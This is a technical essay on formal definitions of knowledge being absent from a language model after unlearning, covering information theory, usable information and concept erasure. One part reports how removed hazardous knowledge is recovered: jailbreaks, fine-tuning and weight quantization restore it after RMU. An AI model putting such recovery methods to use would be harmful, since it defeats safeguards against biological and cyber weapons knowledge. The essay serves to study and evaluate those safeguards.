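# Formal definitions of knowledge absent from a model, relative to who tries to extract it

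## What a claim that a model lacks some knowledge has to specify

A large language model learns by predicting text from a very large corpus. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, come to hold facts, skills and stretches of the corpus itself. Developers want some of that gone, including private addresses, copyrighted passages, and anything that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. They can filter the corpus before training, or they can alter the finished model, a method researchers call machine unlearning. Either way, they end up claiming that the model lacks certain knowledge. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that unlearning can help to remove capabilities that would aid makers of explosives and of biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but warned that the methods often fail.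 Ideally, it said, the model would stay unable to show the behaviour under attacks meant to extract the knowledge, in foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset).

That ideal is in effect a list of ways to get the knowledge out, and formal work starts from such lists. Researchers use ideas from information theory and cryptography to define absence relative to an *extractor* and then bound what the extractor gains. An extractor is any procedure that uses the model to obtain the *target knowledge*.

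### Six things to fix

Suppose a developer announces that it has removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model, and an auditor asks what finding would show the announcement to be false. The developer has no answer until it has fixed six things. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) makes a good worked case. It introduced multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, together with an unlearning method. The method fine-tunes a model so that its activations on hazardous text (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer) move towards those of a novice. The main evaluation fills in the six items like this:

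| Item | What the developer must state | The WMDP evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | Which concept, fact or capability should be missing | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity, in the form of four-option questions |
| Object examined | Activations, weights or a query interface | The query interface: output tokens and their scores |
| Extractor class | The form, access, computation and data of those who try | A user who asks each question once, without worked examples |
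| Baseline | How well they would do without the model | 25%, the rate of blind guessing |
| Measure of success | What counts as obtaining the knowledge | Share of correct answers |
| Tolerance | How large a gain still counts as absence | No figure; only "near random" |

On Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cyber questions, while accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. The biology score is still 4.3 points above guessing, so whether it counts as absence depends on the item in the last row. Sample size also matters. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) score each method on 157 held-out facts in each of two runs and put their uncertainty at up to about 5.5 percentage points. A test of that size cannot support a tolerance of two points.

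In general form, let S(A, M) be the success of extractor A with model M, let C be the extractor class and let ε be the tolerance. The claim of absence becomes:

> for every A in C, S(A, M) ≤ b(A) + ε

Here the baseline b(A) can be the success of the best procedure that has A's computation and A's auxiliary information (what A knows from sources other than the model) but no access to M. It can also be S(A, R), the success of A with a reference model R that all parties accept as lacking the target knowledge.

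The claim must hold for every attack in C, and a team that runs thirty attacks and fails with each has checked only thirty of them. Deeb and Roger note that nobody can try every jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around a model's safeguards), so some may succeed where others failed. They also criticize tests that count the fine-tuning steps needed to bring the knowledge back, because without a baseline the count cannot separate knowledge that was there all along from knowledge the model has just learned.

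### One model, several verdicts

The user in the table has *black-box access*, meaning they can only query the model. Someone who holds the weights has *white-box access*. The evidence does not show that every white-box extractor beats every black-box one.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, researchers trained a probe on each layer using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that their method had done more than mask the knowledge superficially.

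An automated search for adversarial prompts also failed. It too needs the weights, because it uses gradients to guide each change to the prompt. It had not succeeded after 2,500 steps on a second unlearned model, Yi-34B, where fewer than 50 steps had been enough before unlearning. But Deeb and Roger report that hand-crafted jailbreaks, which require only the ability to query the model, do work against RMU (the method's later name) on models where probes fail.

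An attacker then received the weights and some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, fine-tuned the model on those facts, and tested it on other, independent ones. For knowledge from the original training, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of the level that the model without unlearning reached after the same fine-tuning, for every unlearning method tested. The released Zephyr-7B with RMU regained most of the accuracy it had lost. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) still describes unlearning after training as something that fine-tuning can rapidly undo, and filtering the training data as more resistant. So a linear probe does not detect the knowledge in the Zephyr model, but an attacker can recover most of it by fine-tuning.

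The disagreement can also go the other way. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that, in models that pass the standard output tests after unlearning, a linear probe on the activations could still detect whether a text belonged to the *forget set*, the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove. This probe predicted whether a text was in a dataset, whereas the probe in *The WMDP Benchmark* predicted the right answer to a question. It also needs a careful baseline, since a probe can separate two collections of text that differ in subject even in a model that trained on neither. A retrained reference model would show how much of the probe's score comes from such differences in subject.

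The claim has to specify the measure as well as the extractor, because the same attack can appear to succeed on one measure and fail on another. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on text that contained no direct answers to the test questions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.48, close to the original 0.52. The score for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, against an original 5.92, because the model mostly repeated a single token. An auditor who used the multiple-choice test would conclude that the knowledge had been recovered, while one who read the written answers would conclude that it was gone. A modified attack then raised the written score to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 0.40.

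The claim must also specify which version of the weights it covers. Many users run a compressed copy that stores each weight in 4 bits, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under that compression. A finding about the full-precision weights therefore does not carry over to the compressed copy.

### Concepts, facts and capabilities

Three sorts of target knowledge appear in this literature, and a guarantee about one says little about the others.

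A *labelled concept* is a property of the input, such as membership in the forget set, that someone might predict from a representation (the activations at some layer). The model stays fixed and the inputs vary. The concept is absent if predictors in the chosen class do no better with the representation than with a constant guess. A developer can make the concept absent at one layer while the model still answers every question on the subject by another path.

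The absence of a *specific fact* is harder to define because nothing varies. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and the model's weights are fixed. Deeb and Roger therefore use a counterfactual: unlearning has removed the fact if the resulting weights would not be predictably different had the founding year been 1949. This definition makes sense only for questions whose answers nobody could realistically guess. General knowledge already rules out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method should get credit or blame for that.

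A *capability*, such as writing code or designing a synthesis route, has no single answer that one could imagine being different. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover capabilities, because they know of no good way to split coding into independent pieces, reveal some and test the rest. A deeper difficulty, described in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), is that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of seemingly benign knowledge. A model could lack every fact on a list of forbidden facts and still work out the forbidden result from permitted ones.

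In practice, developers test for capabilities with questions about facts, which causes two problems. Experts removed the questions they judged sensitive from *The WMDP Benchmark* before publication, so it tests knowledge related to the dangerous knowledge rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning also sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary virology and computer security, which nobody had intended to remove.

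### Measuring a fact in bits

The counterfactual definition can be stated exactly in information theory. The *entropy* of a variable Y measures uncertainty about it and is defined as H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over Y's possible values. An even choice between 1948 and 1949 has one bit of entropy, an even choice among four options has two, and a certain answer has none. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone sees X. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Deeb and Roger count a fact as fully removed if and only if I(U(θ);Y) = 0, where Y is the answer to a question about the fact, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning procedure.

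Successful guesses give a lower bound on this quantity. By Fano's inequality, if a predictor of a two-valued Y errs with probability p ≤ ½, then H(Y|X) is at most h(p), the entropy of a coin with bias p. So if someone names the right year nine times in ten, X carries at least 0.53 of the one bit. Goel and colleagues use a looser form of the inequality, whose bound never rises above zero for a two-valued label, so an auditor needs the sharper form. Failed guesses prove much less, because the predictor may have been too weak.

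By the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on X can increase the information it carries about Y: for any function t, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Activations and outputs are functions of the weights and the prompt. If the weights carry no information about the answer, neither does anything an extractor computes from them, provided the extractor adds nothing related to the answer or the weights. The converse does not hold, because outputs can reveal nothing about a fact that the weights fully contain.

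Zero mutual information would thus be a very strong guarantee, but mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because an observer with infinite computation could decrypt them, yet nobody without the key can read them. By the same measure, a model that held a fact only under unbreakable encryption would count as holding it in full. The paper's alternative, usable information, counts only what predictors from a fixed family can extract.

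### Removal, suppression and deleted data

*Suppression* makes a fact hard to reach, while *removal*, for Deeb and Roger, means that the weights no longer contain it. In the template, a claim of suppression restricts C to extractors who work within certain limits, often users of the query interface. A claim of removal must cover people who have the weights and can change them. Either can be useful. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) consider suppression enough, in standard conditions, against a user who tries to make a model reproduce copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge they ask for "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the methods they survey achieves it.

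That standard, though, applies to data rather than knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" to mean eliminating the influence of particular training examples on the parameters, and shows that this may change the outputs very little. If a developer deletes every document that contains a phone number and retrains from scratch, the new model may still produce the number from what it has learned about other numbers. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, but these included personal photographs that happened to show Mickey Mouse, and it draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request. Even if someone's medical records are removed, the model may infer the diagnosis when a user's prompt gives that person's age and address, because the records of similar people remain in the training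 data.

The developer must also decide what to delete, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary. To remove Spiderman, it would have to decide whether to drop photographs of people in Halloween costumes, or all comic books. Bogen and colleagues see no clean set of examples to delete for "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", which is a pattern the model has learned across many sources.

### Two kinds of indistinguishability

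Guarantees about deleted data compare two probability distributions over models, one produced by unlearning and the other by retraining. Each procedure yields a distribution because training involves chance. A *test* takes one model as input and outputs yes or no, and its *advantage* is the difference in how often it outputs yes between the two distributions.

Under *statistical indistinguishability*, no test has more than a small advantage, even with unlimited computation. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses a common version, (ε, δ)-certified unlearning. For every set T of models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in T is at most e^ε times the probability that training without the data does, plus δ, and the same holds with the two exchanged. (This ε limits a ratio of probabilities and differs from the tolerance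 in the template.) With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, an outcome that has a 20% chance after retraining has at most about a 22% chance after unlearning. The small difference that remains can matter, since according to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), traces of the forgotten samples may persist in a classifier's decision boundary even when the classifier meets such a guarantee.

*Computational indistinguishability* requires only that no efficient test can tell two distributions apart, where efficient means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The output of a good pseudorandom generator is indistinguishable from random bits in this sense, although an unlimited computer could tell them apart by trying every seed. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a game. An adversary receives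 an unlearned model and a retrained one in random order, either as weights or as query interfaces, and must say which is which. Guessing wins half the time, so unlearning succeeds if no efficient adversary wins with probability above ½ plus a *negligible* amount, one that shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every constant c as a security parameter λ grows. For example, 2^−λ is negligible but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. Cryptographers like this threshold because an adversary who repeats the attack a polynomial number of times still gains only a negligible advantage. However, the definition describes what happens as λ grows, and a trained model has one fixed size, so an auditor needs a specific computing budget and a specific number for ε, the largest advantage allowed.

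Either kind of indistinguishability yields the template, with the reference model R as the baseline. One possible test runs an extractor A on the model in question, M, and answers yes if A obtains the target knowledge. The test's advantage is the gap between S(A, M) and S(A, R). If no test in the class has an advantage above ε, then no extractor whose success the class can check does more than ε better on M than on R. This doesn't limit S(A, R) itself, so if the retrained model can still produce the phone number, the certified model may produce it just as often.

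## Why absence against an unlimited extractor is out of reach

The strictest definition of absence is zero mutual information, which Deeb and Roger use for facts. In general form, it requires I(M;Y) = 0, where Y is the target knowledge and M is whatever the extractor may examine, such as the weights or the outputs. It needs no reference model and sets no limit on the extractor. *Non-Stochastic Private Function Evaluation* (2020) traces the idea to perfect secrecy in cryptography, Claude Shannon's condition that an observation be statistically independent of the secret. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, apply it to trained models and require that no observer can infer anything about a chosen feature from the outputs "beyond prior knowledge".

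Where it holds, this guarantee covers even extractors that nobody has thought of yet. Extractors are still limited if the outputs carry a little information about the feature. By Fano's inequality, if the outputs carry at most 0.01 bits about an evenly balanced yes-or-no feature, no extractor can guess the feature correctly more than about 56% of the time. Xu and Strohmer also cap the accuracy that the model may lose on its proper task, because otherwise a model that gave every input the same output would qualify.

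The trouble starts when someone applies the definition to a particular model and a particular fact.

### Who chooses the possible worlds

Mutual information relates two random variables, but an auditor has one set of weights and one true answer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* when they tried to measure how much of a text a language model has memorised. They could not define the probabilities in the formula with a single trained model and a single sample. To apply the formula to the founding year of the World Health Organization, someone has to make up a second world in which the year was 1949, a probability for each world, and a training run in each. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) measures the information between a model and its training data with the data drawn from an "analysis distribution over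 datasets", which the analyst explicitly supplies.

The choice can change whether the founding year counts as absent. Suppose the corpus also mentions that the organisation turned fifty in 1998, and unlearning removes only the sentences that state the founding year. If the analyst's 1949 world differs only in those sentences, the unlearned weights are the same in both worlds and carry zero bits about the year, although anyone can subtract 50 from 1998. If the analyst also moves the anniversary to 1999, the same procedure leaves the full bit in the weights. The probabilities also matter if the definition allows a tolerance. An analyst who gives 1948 a 99% chance starts with 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so even a model that states the year on request stays within a tolerance of 0.1 bits.

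Morris and colleagues avoid needing the missing probabilities by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A model holds information about a text to the extent that this program is shorter when it can consult the model. The definition needs no alternative worlds, but no algorithm can compute the length, so the researchers estimate it with a compression scheme that encodes a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the text. Good compression is evidence that the model holds the text, but poor compression does not show that the model lacks it, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. Changing the programming language can also change the length by up to a constant, which could easily exceed the few bits in a date.

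In one experiment, researchers trained small language models on random bitstrings of known entropy, which let them measure the stored information exactly. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A limited guarantee does hold against unlimited extractors. Weights that fill b bits cannot carry more than b bits about the training data, and for independent documents, the amounts held about each one sum to at most b bits. The paper mentions a recent model that takes up 32 GB and learned from about 7 TB of text, so most of the detail in that text must be missing from the model, though this counting argument doesn't identify which detail.

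### Knowledge that follows from other knowledge

Even with an agreed family of worlds, the developer has to remove everything from which the target knowledge follows. If Y is a function of facts that the model keeps, an extractor with unlimited computation can work it out, and I(M;Y) equals H(Y) even if the developer deleted every direct statement of Y. Checking the retained facts one at a time will not expose the problem. For example, if Y is whether two independent fair coin flips match, neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it.

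Mathematics is the extreme case, since a theorem follows from its axioms and a long enough search will find the proof. Morris and colleagues use the example of a training document that gives the value of 2^100, a 31-digit number. A model that can do arithmetic may produce this number without ever having seen the document. Since 2^100 has the same value in every possible world, H(Y) = 0, and the mutual information I(M;Y) is 0 for every model. By this measure, the number is completely absent even from a model that always prints it on request.

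A synthesis procedure probably lies in between. Parts of it may depend on facts that only experiments can supply, but an extractor with unlimited computation might derive a good deal of it from general physics and chemistry. To prevent that, the developer would also have to remove the general science from the model, and even then the extractor could supply it from a textbook.

Information-based definitions of unlearning often require less than the removal of all information about the forgotten data. *LoTUS* (2025) defines unlearning as removing what is specific to the forget set while keeping the "global information" that the model captured from the training data as a whole. Morris and colleagues subtract whatever a reference model of the data already explains, and for deleted records Xu and Strohmer count only the information that the forget set adds to the retained data. These definitions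 are workable because they let the model keep knowledge that can be deduced, but for a hazardous capability, the deducible knowledge may be what matters.

### Ciphertext and ready-made answers

Allowing unlimited computation also produces the opposite error, counting knowledge as present because the weights determine the answer, even though nobody can extract it. Besides the intercepted messages, Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published key. Someone with that key and infinite computation could recover the plaintext from the ciphertext.

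If a developer stores a hazardous protocol in the weights only as RSA ciphertext and destroys the private key, the model still counts as holding the full protocol when the extractor is unlimited. There is some reason to count it this way, because someone may find a fast way to break RSA, but doing so puts a model that may never be dangerous in the same class as one that is dangerous today.

Encryption can reduce the mutual information to zero only if the ciphertext no longer determines the message. If the developer XORs each bit of the protocol with a fresh random bit and then destroys the random bits, every ciphertext is equally likely for any protocol, so the ciphertext left in the weights is noise.

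An unlimited class of extractors also includes a program that prints "1948" without consulting the model and is always right. If the claim of absence sets a fixed threshold, such as 25% correct, this program refutes the claim for every model. If the baseline is the best that any program could do without the model, the baseline is 100% and every model counts as lacking the knowledge. A definition can avoid both problems by measuring the gain over a baseline and fixing the extractor before the world is drawn. A program that always prints "1948" is then right in only half of the worlds, and an extractor can do better only by using the model.

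Real attacks have the same flaw in a milder form. As Morris and colleagues point out, people can coerce a language model into producing almost any string, so the output alone proves little. A search that adjusts a prompt until the model produces a known target has already used the target, and a long enough prompt can contain the whole answer. (What an extractor knows from elsewhere causes a separate problem, since it may combine with a model that is harmless alone.)

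### What a perfect probe would find

An auditor testing for a labelled concept doesn't need to invent worlds, because the inputs vary and the auditor can sample them. But unlimited extractors can still make the question meaningless, as a dispute over probes showed. Researchers had trained probes on the vectors that BERT, an early language model from Google, computes for each word. When a probe predicted parts of speech well, they took this as a sign that BERT encoded grammar. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether such a probe reveals structure in the representation or has just learned the task. They proposed favouring probes that do well on the real task and poorly on a control task with random labels.

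Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that if probing means estimating mutual information, there is no difference between the two. Let T be the grammatical label and R the representation. For any probe, H(T) minus its average prediction loss is a lower bound on I(T;R), and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train, however complex.

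They then proved that a perfect probe would be pointless. If BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, an observer with unlimited computation can recover the sentence S from its vectors R. The data-processing inequality then applies in both directions, so I(T;R) = I(T;S), and the vectors contain exactly as much information about the grammar T as the sentence does. The proof does not depend on anything BERT has learned. If someone drew a random vector for each sentence, the vectors would almost surely all differ, and they would contain just as much information about grammar. An auditor who asks whether a layer contains information about pathogens would get the same answer for a trained network and an untrained one, as long as the layer gives different texts different vectors. The proof ignores rounding, but rounding would change the answer only if it gave the same vectors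 to texts that differ in the concept.

Pimentel and colleagues used probes of limited size to compare BERT's vectors in eleven languages with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT's vectors cannot carry less information, because they determine the word. Yet the estimated gain in information about parts of speech was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits out of 3.03. The negative values arose because the probes could not learn to find all the information from a finite training set. Pimentel and colleagues accept that Hewitt and Liang may instead have been interested in how easily a probe can extract the information, and they urge researchers to define that formally. They name the usable information of Xu and colleagues as a possible earlier attempt.

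### Erasing one labelled concept

A developer can defeat even an unlimited extractor by merging inputs on purpose, so that the representation no longer distinguishes those that differ in the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out the price. Let X be the original representation, Y the concept, and Z the erased representation, which a function computes from X alone. Erasure is perfect if I(Z;Y) = 0. The paper assumes that X takes finitely many values and that no value occurs in two concept groups, so X determines Y. Perfect erasure then implies:

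> I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|Y) ≤ H(X|Y)

The proof starts from the identity I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y) − I(Z;Y|X). I(Z;Y) is zero because the erasure is perfect, and I(Z;Y|X) is zero because Z depends on Y only through X, so I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|Y) ≤ H(X|Y). Since X determines Y, this bound equals H(X) − H(Y), which means erasure removes at least H(Y) bits, the entropy of the concept. A representation that keeps more than H(X|Y) bits about X must leak at least one bit about the concept for every extra bit.

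One bit for a yes-or-no concept sounds cheap, but the damage can spread. Suppose a representation records whether a question is hazardous and whether it concerns virology. Half of the questions are hazardous, and virology accounts for 80% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. The representation then has 1.72 bits of entropy, and erasing the hazard leaves at most 0.72. Two different functions reach that limit:

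| Question | Share | Deterministic function | Randomised function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, virology | 40% | "typical" | "virology" (¼) or "unclear" (¾) |
| Hazardous, other subject | 10% | "atypical" | "other" |
| Harmless, virology | 10% | "atypical" | "virology" |
| Harmless, other subject | 40% | "typical" | "other" (¼) or "unclear" (¾) |

Under either function, hazardous and harmless questions produce each output equally often, so no extractor can use the output to tell them apart. But the deterministic function also destroys all information about the subject, because 80% of virology questions come out as "typical" and so do 80% of the others. The randomised function identifies the subject of 40% of the questions and so keeps 0.4 of the original one bit. No perfect erasure can keep more, so at least 0.6 bits about the subject must be lost, even though removing them was not the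 goal. An output that occurs only for virology questions must be equally common among hazardous and harmless questions, so it can cover at most 20% of each, because only 20% of the harmless ones concern virology. The same limit applies to "other". The bound doesn't take into account which bits are useful.

The paper's erasure function reaches the bound when every group has the same number of representations and, after reordering, the same probabilities, as in the table. It maps each group one to one onto a shared set of outputs, so that each output has the same probability in every group. The paper also states that groups with different probabilities cannot reach the bound, but its argument covers only deterministic functions. For example, if two equally common groups have probabilities ½ and ½ in one and ¾ and ¼ in the other, a deterministic function would have to give every input the same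 output to hide the group, which would keep no information.

A randomised function can produce three outputs with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ in both groups. In the first group, it sends one representation to the first output and splits the other evenly between the remaining two. In the second group, it sends the rarer representation to the third output and splits the more common one two to one between the first and second. Anyone who knows the group can still recover the exact representation from the output, so this function keeps the full 0.91 bits that the bound allows. This is consistent with *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022), which reports from earlier work on perfect privacy that the upper and lower bounds are equal whenever the useful data determine the private data. According to *Extended Functional Representation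 Lemma* (2024), a mechanism that sees both kinds of data can keep some information if and only if the private data do not fully determine the useful data.

All of these constructions require knowing the probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* justifies its finite-support assumption with the example of word vectors, since English has finitely many words. In tests on synthetic data with known groups, earlier linear methods kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while several nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost most of the other information. The paper's method showed no leakage, but it reached the bound only when the groups had matching probabilities.

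The researchers then removed gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. Their method leaked less than the alternatives and preserved about as much as the other nonlinear methods. But they had to estimate the probabilities from samples, and the proof of zero leakage does not cover errors in those estimates. They also measured leakage by training a small neural network to predict the concept, which gives only a lower bound on what an unlimited extractor could find.

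## Usable information: what a limited predictor can get out

Guarantees against unlimited extractors are mostly unachievable, so a developer has to say which extractors a guarantee covers. Xu and colleagues do this by fixing a family V of predictors in advance. They measure how much an input X, such as a layer's activations, improves the family's best prediction of a target Y.

### Entropy for a fixed family

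A predictor f in V takes either an input x or a null input ∅, which carries no information, and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. A predictor that gave the truth a probability of ½ loses one bit, and one that was certain and right loses nothing. The *predictive V-entropy* is the lowest average loss that the family can reach, and *V-information*, or usable information, is the amount by which the input lowers it:

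> H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]
>
> H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]
>
> I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The baseline is the best guess that V allows without the input, and a claim of absence takes the form I_V(X→Y) ≤ ε.

Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, *optional ignorance*. If some predictor in V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every input and for ∅. Neural networks whose weights are all trainable satisfy this condition, because setting some weights to zero makes the network ignore its input. Under this condition, V-information is never negative, and it is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

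Both properties can fail without the condition. Suppose 90% of the answers are "yes" and X is pure noise. If the predictors can assign "yes" a probability of 90% when they receive an input but must assign it 50% when they receive none, the baseline loss is 1 bit and the loss with the input is 0.47 bits. The noise then appears to carry 0.53 bits about the answer. An auditor who compares a well-trained probe with a badly chosen constant guess makes the same mistake.

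Familiar measures correspond to particular choices of V. If V contains every function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For linear regression, let each predictor output a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of x plus a constant and whose variance is ½ in every dimension. Its loss in natural-log units is then the squared error plus a constant. The best guess without the input is the mean of Y, and its expected squared error is the total variance of Y. The best linear prediction leaves only the unexplained part, so V-information equals the total variance times R², the share of variance that the regression explains. (For linear classifiers and a labelled concept, zero V-information amounts to equal average representations in all classes.)

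Enlarging the family can lower both entropies, so their difference, the V-information, can rise or fall. Suppose again that 90% of the answers are "yes", but that X now reveals the answer. If a family can use X but its only constant guesses are 50/50 and complete certainty, its V-information is 1 bit. Adding a constant guess of 90% "yes" improves the baseline, and V-information falls to 0.47 bits. Enlarging the family can't reduce V-information if every family compared includes all constant guesses, as the usual classifiers do. The baseline is then H(Y) for all of them, and an upper bound for a large family also holds for the smaller families inside it.

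### Computation can create usable information

Processing data can increase its V-information about a target, although it can never increase the mutual information. If t is a decryption program and V a class of text classifiers, then I_V(X→Y) is close to zero for the ciphertext X and much larger for the plaintext t(X). Xu and colleagues regard this as a merit, since it explains why a network's learned features are more useful than raw pixels. It is a serious weakness for a claim of absence, because information that V cannot extract from the data may become extractable after further processing.

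Suppose a layer stores the two coin flips from earlier as +1 or −1 in two separate activations, and Y is whether they match. A logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) can do no better than predict 50/50, so its V-information is exactly zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 when the flips match and −1 when they don't, and the same kind of classifier can now extract the full bit. An auditor who had certified the first layer would have learned nothing about the second, even though the model does the multiplication as part of its own computation.

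Xu and Strohmer bound the mutual information between a feature and the released data, and the data-processing inequality extends that bound to every representation and prediction computed from those data. A V-information bound extends only to processing steps that V already includes. If f∘t (first t, then f) belongs to V whenever f does, then any predictor in V that works on t(X) gives a predictor in V that works on X, so processing by t cannot raise V-information. Linear predictors have this property for linear maps but not for the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. The family of all polynomial-time predictors has it for every polynomial-time step, but proving that no such predictor succeeds usually requires an unproven assumption from cryptography.

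Xu and colleagues tested how well protection against one family carries over to another. They took methods from research on fairness, which train features so that an adversary cannot predict a sensitive attribute, and ran them on three datasets where the attribute was gender, age or a combination of the two. The adversaries were a predictor that takes a distance-weighted vote among training examples and neural networks with two and three layers. The features usually leaked least to the adversary they had been trained against and more to the others. In one case, a two-layer network attacked features trained against the voting predictor and reached an AUC of 0.857. (AUC is the probability that an attacker ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

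### When the leak is rare

V-information is an average over inputs, so it can be small even when the activations fully reveal the secret on some of them. Let Y be a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. On 1% of inputs the activations show the bit plainly, and on the rest they contain no information about it. The best predictor identifies the bit with certainty on that 1% and assigns probability 1/2 to each value elsewhere, so its average loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 bits. Without the activations the loss would be 1 bit, so the V-information is only 0.01 bits.

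Tolerances of this size occur in practice. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns V-information into pass-or-fail tests for datasets and accepts "no usable information" when the estimate is below 0.01 bits. A secret readable on 0.9% of inputs, or 90 patients in a file of 10,000, would pass this test.

Three representations with the same secret show how little the average reveals:

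| What the activations contain | Family V | V-information | Best accuracy | Inputs that show the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The secret on 1% of inputs, zero on the rest | Logistic regression | 0.01 bits | 50.5% | 1% |
| A noisy copy on every input, right 55.9% of the time | Logistic regression | 0.01 bits | 55.9% | None |
| The secret on 1% of inputs, a random bit on the rest, and a marker that distinguishes them | Logistic regression | 0.00007 bits | 50.5% | 1% |
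| The same as in the row above | Predictors that can use the marker | 0.01 bits | 50.5% | 1% |

*Pointwise V-information* (PVI) scores single examples. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a study of how online product listings influence AI agents, define it as

> PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ is the best predictor in V with the input and g is the best one without it. The mean of PVI is V-information. In the table's first row, PVI is 1 bit on the inputs that leak and 0 on the others, so a developer could limit the share of inputs with a high PVI as well as the mean.

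A single score is weak evidence of a leak. A predictor that gives 90% to one side of a fair coin scores +0.85 bits when it is right and −2.32 when it is wrong. An auditor has to vary the secret, or examine many similar inputs, to tell a leak from a lucky guess. The auditor can also miss rare leaks. If 1% of inputs leak, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of them.

PVI can also miss a leak when V is too simple. In the third row, the best logistic regression for the whole population gives the true bit a probability of only 50.5% on the leaking inputs, which is a PVI of 0.014 bits. A logistic regression fitted to those inputs alone would predict the secret perfectly. Frey and Ethayarajh warn against calling the average PVI of a subgroup its V-information, because the predictor was fitted to a different distribution. An auditor who suspects one group leaks should fit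 a new probe to that group.

### What the model adds to something else

Often the relevant baseline is some other source of information, B, rather than a constant guess. *Conditional V-information* measures what X adds to it:

> I_V(X→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,X)

Zhang and colleagues use this to look for shortcuts in datasets. In one collection of tweets, the full text contained 0.649 bits of usable information about whether a tweet was hate speech, merely offensive or neither, and a list of offensive words alone contained 0.563 bits. The rest of the text added enough to pass a test with a threshold of 0.01 bits but not 0.1 bits.

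For a claim of absence, B could be a reference model's activations on the same text, so that I_V(X→Y|B) measures what the model under test adds. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use this quantity to compare representations, and call two representations functionally similar under V if neither adds anything to the other. They show that "stitching" can measure it. To apply this to unlearning, an auditor would train a map from the reference model's activations into the unlearned model's, run the unlearned model's output head on the result, and check whether the loss rises above the unlearned model's normal loss. If it doesn't, the unlearned model's activations add nothing to the reference model's for predictors that end in that head.

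That restriction matters because the output head may be the part of the model that doesn't use the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proves, for a simple model with Gaussian noise, that hidden activations can hold information about a secret while the outputs reveal very little, if the head is almost insensitive to the direction in which the activations store the secret. An extractor who reads the activations directly doesn't need the head to get that information.

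Conditional V-information can also be larger than unconditional V-information, as happens with one of the two coin flips when B is the other flip.

### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

A probe from V gives a lower bound on V-information, just as any probe does on mutual information. If its expected loss is L, then

> I_V(X→Y) ≥ H_V(Y|∅) − L

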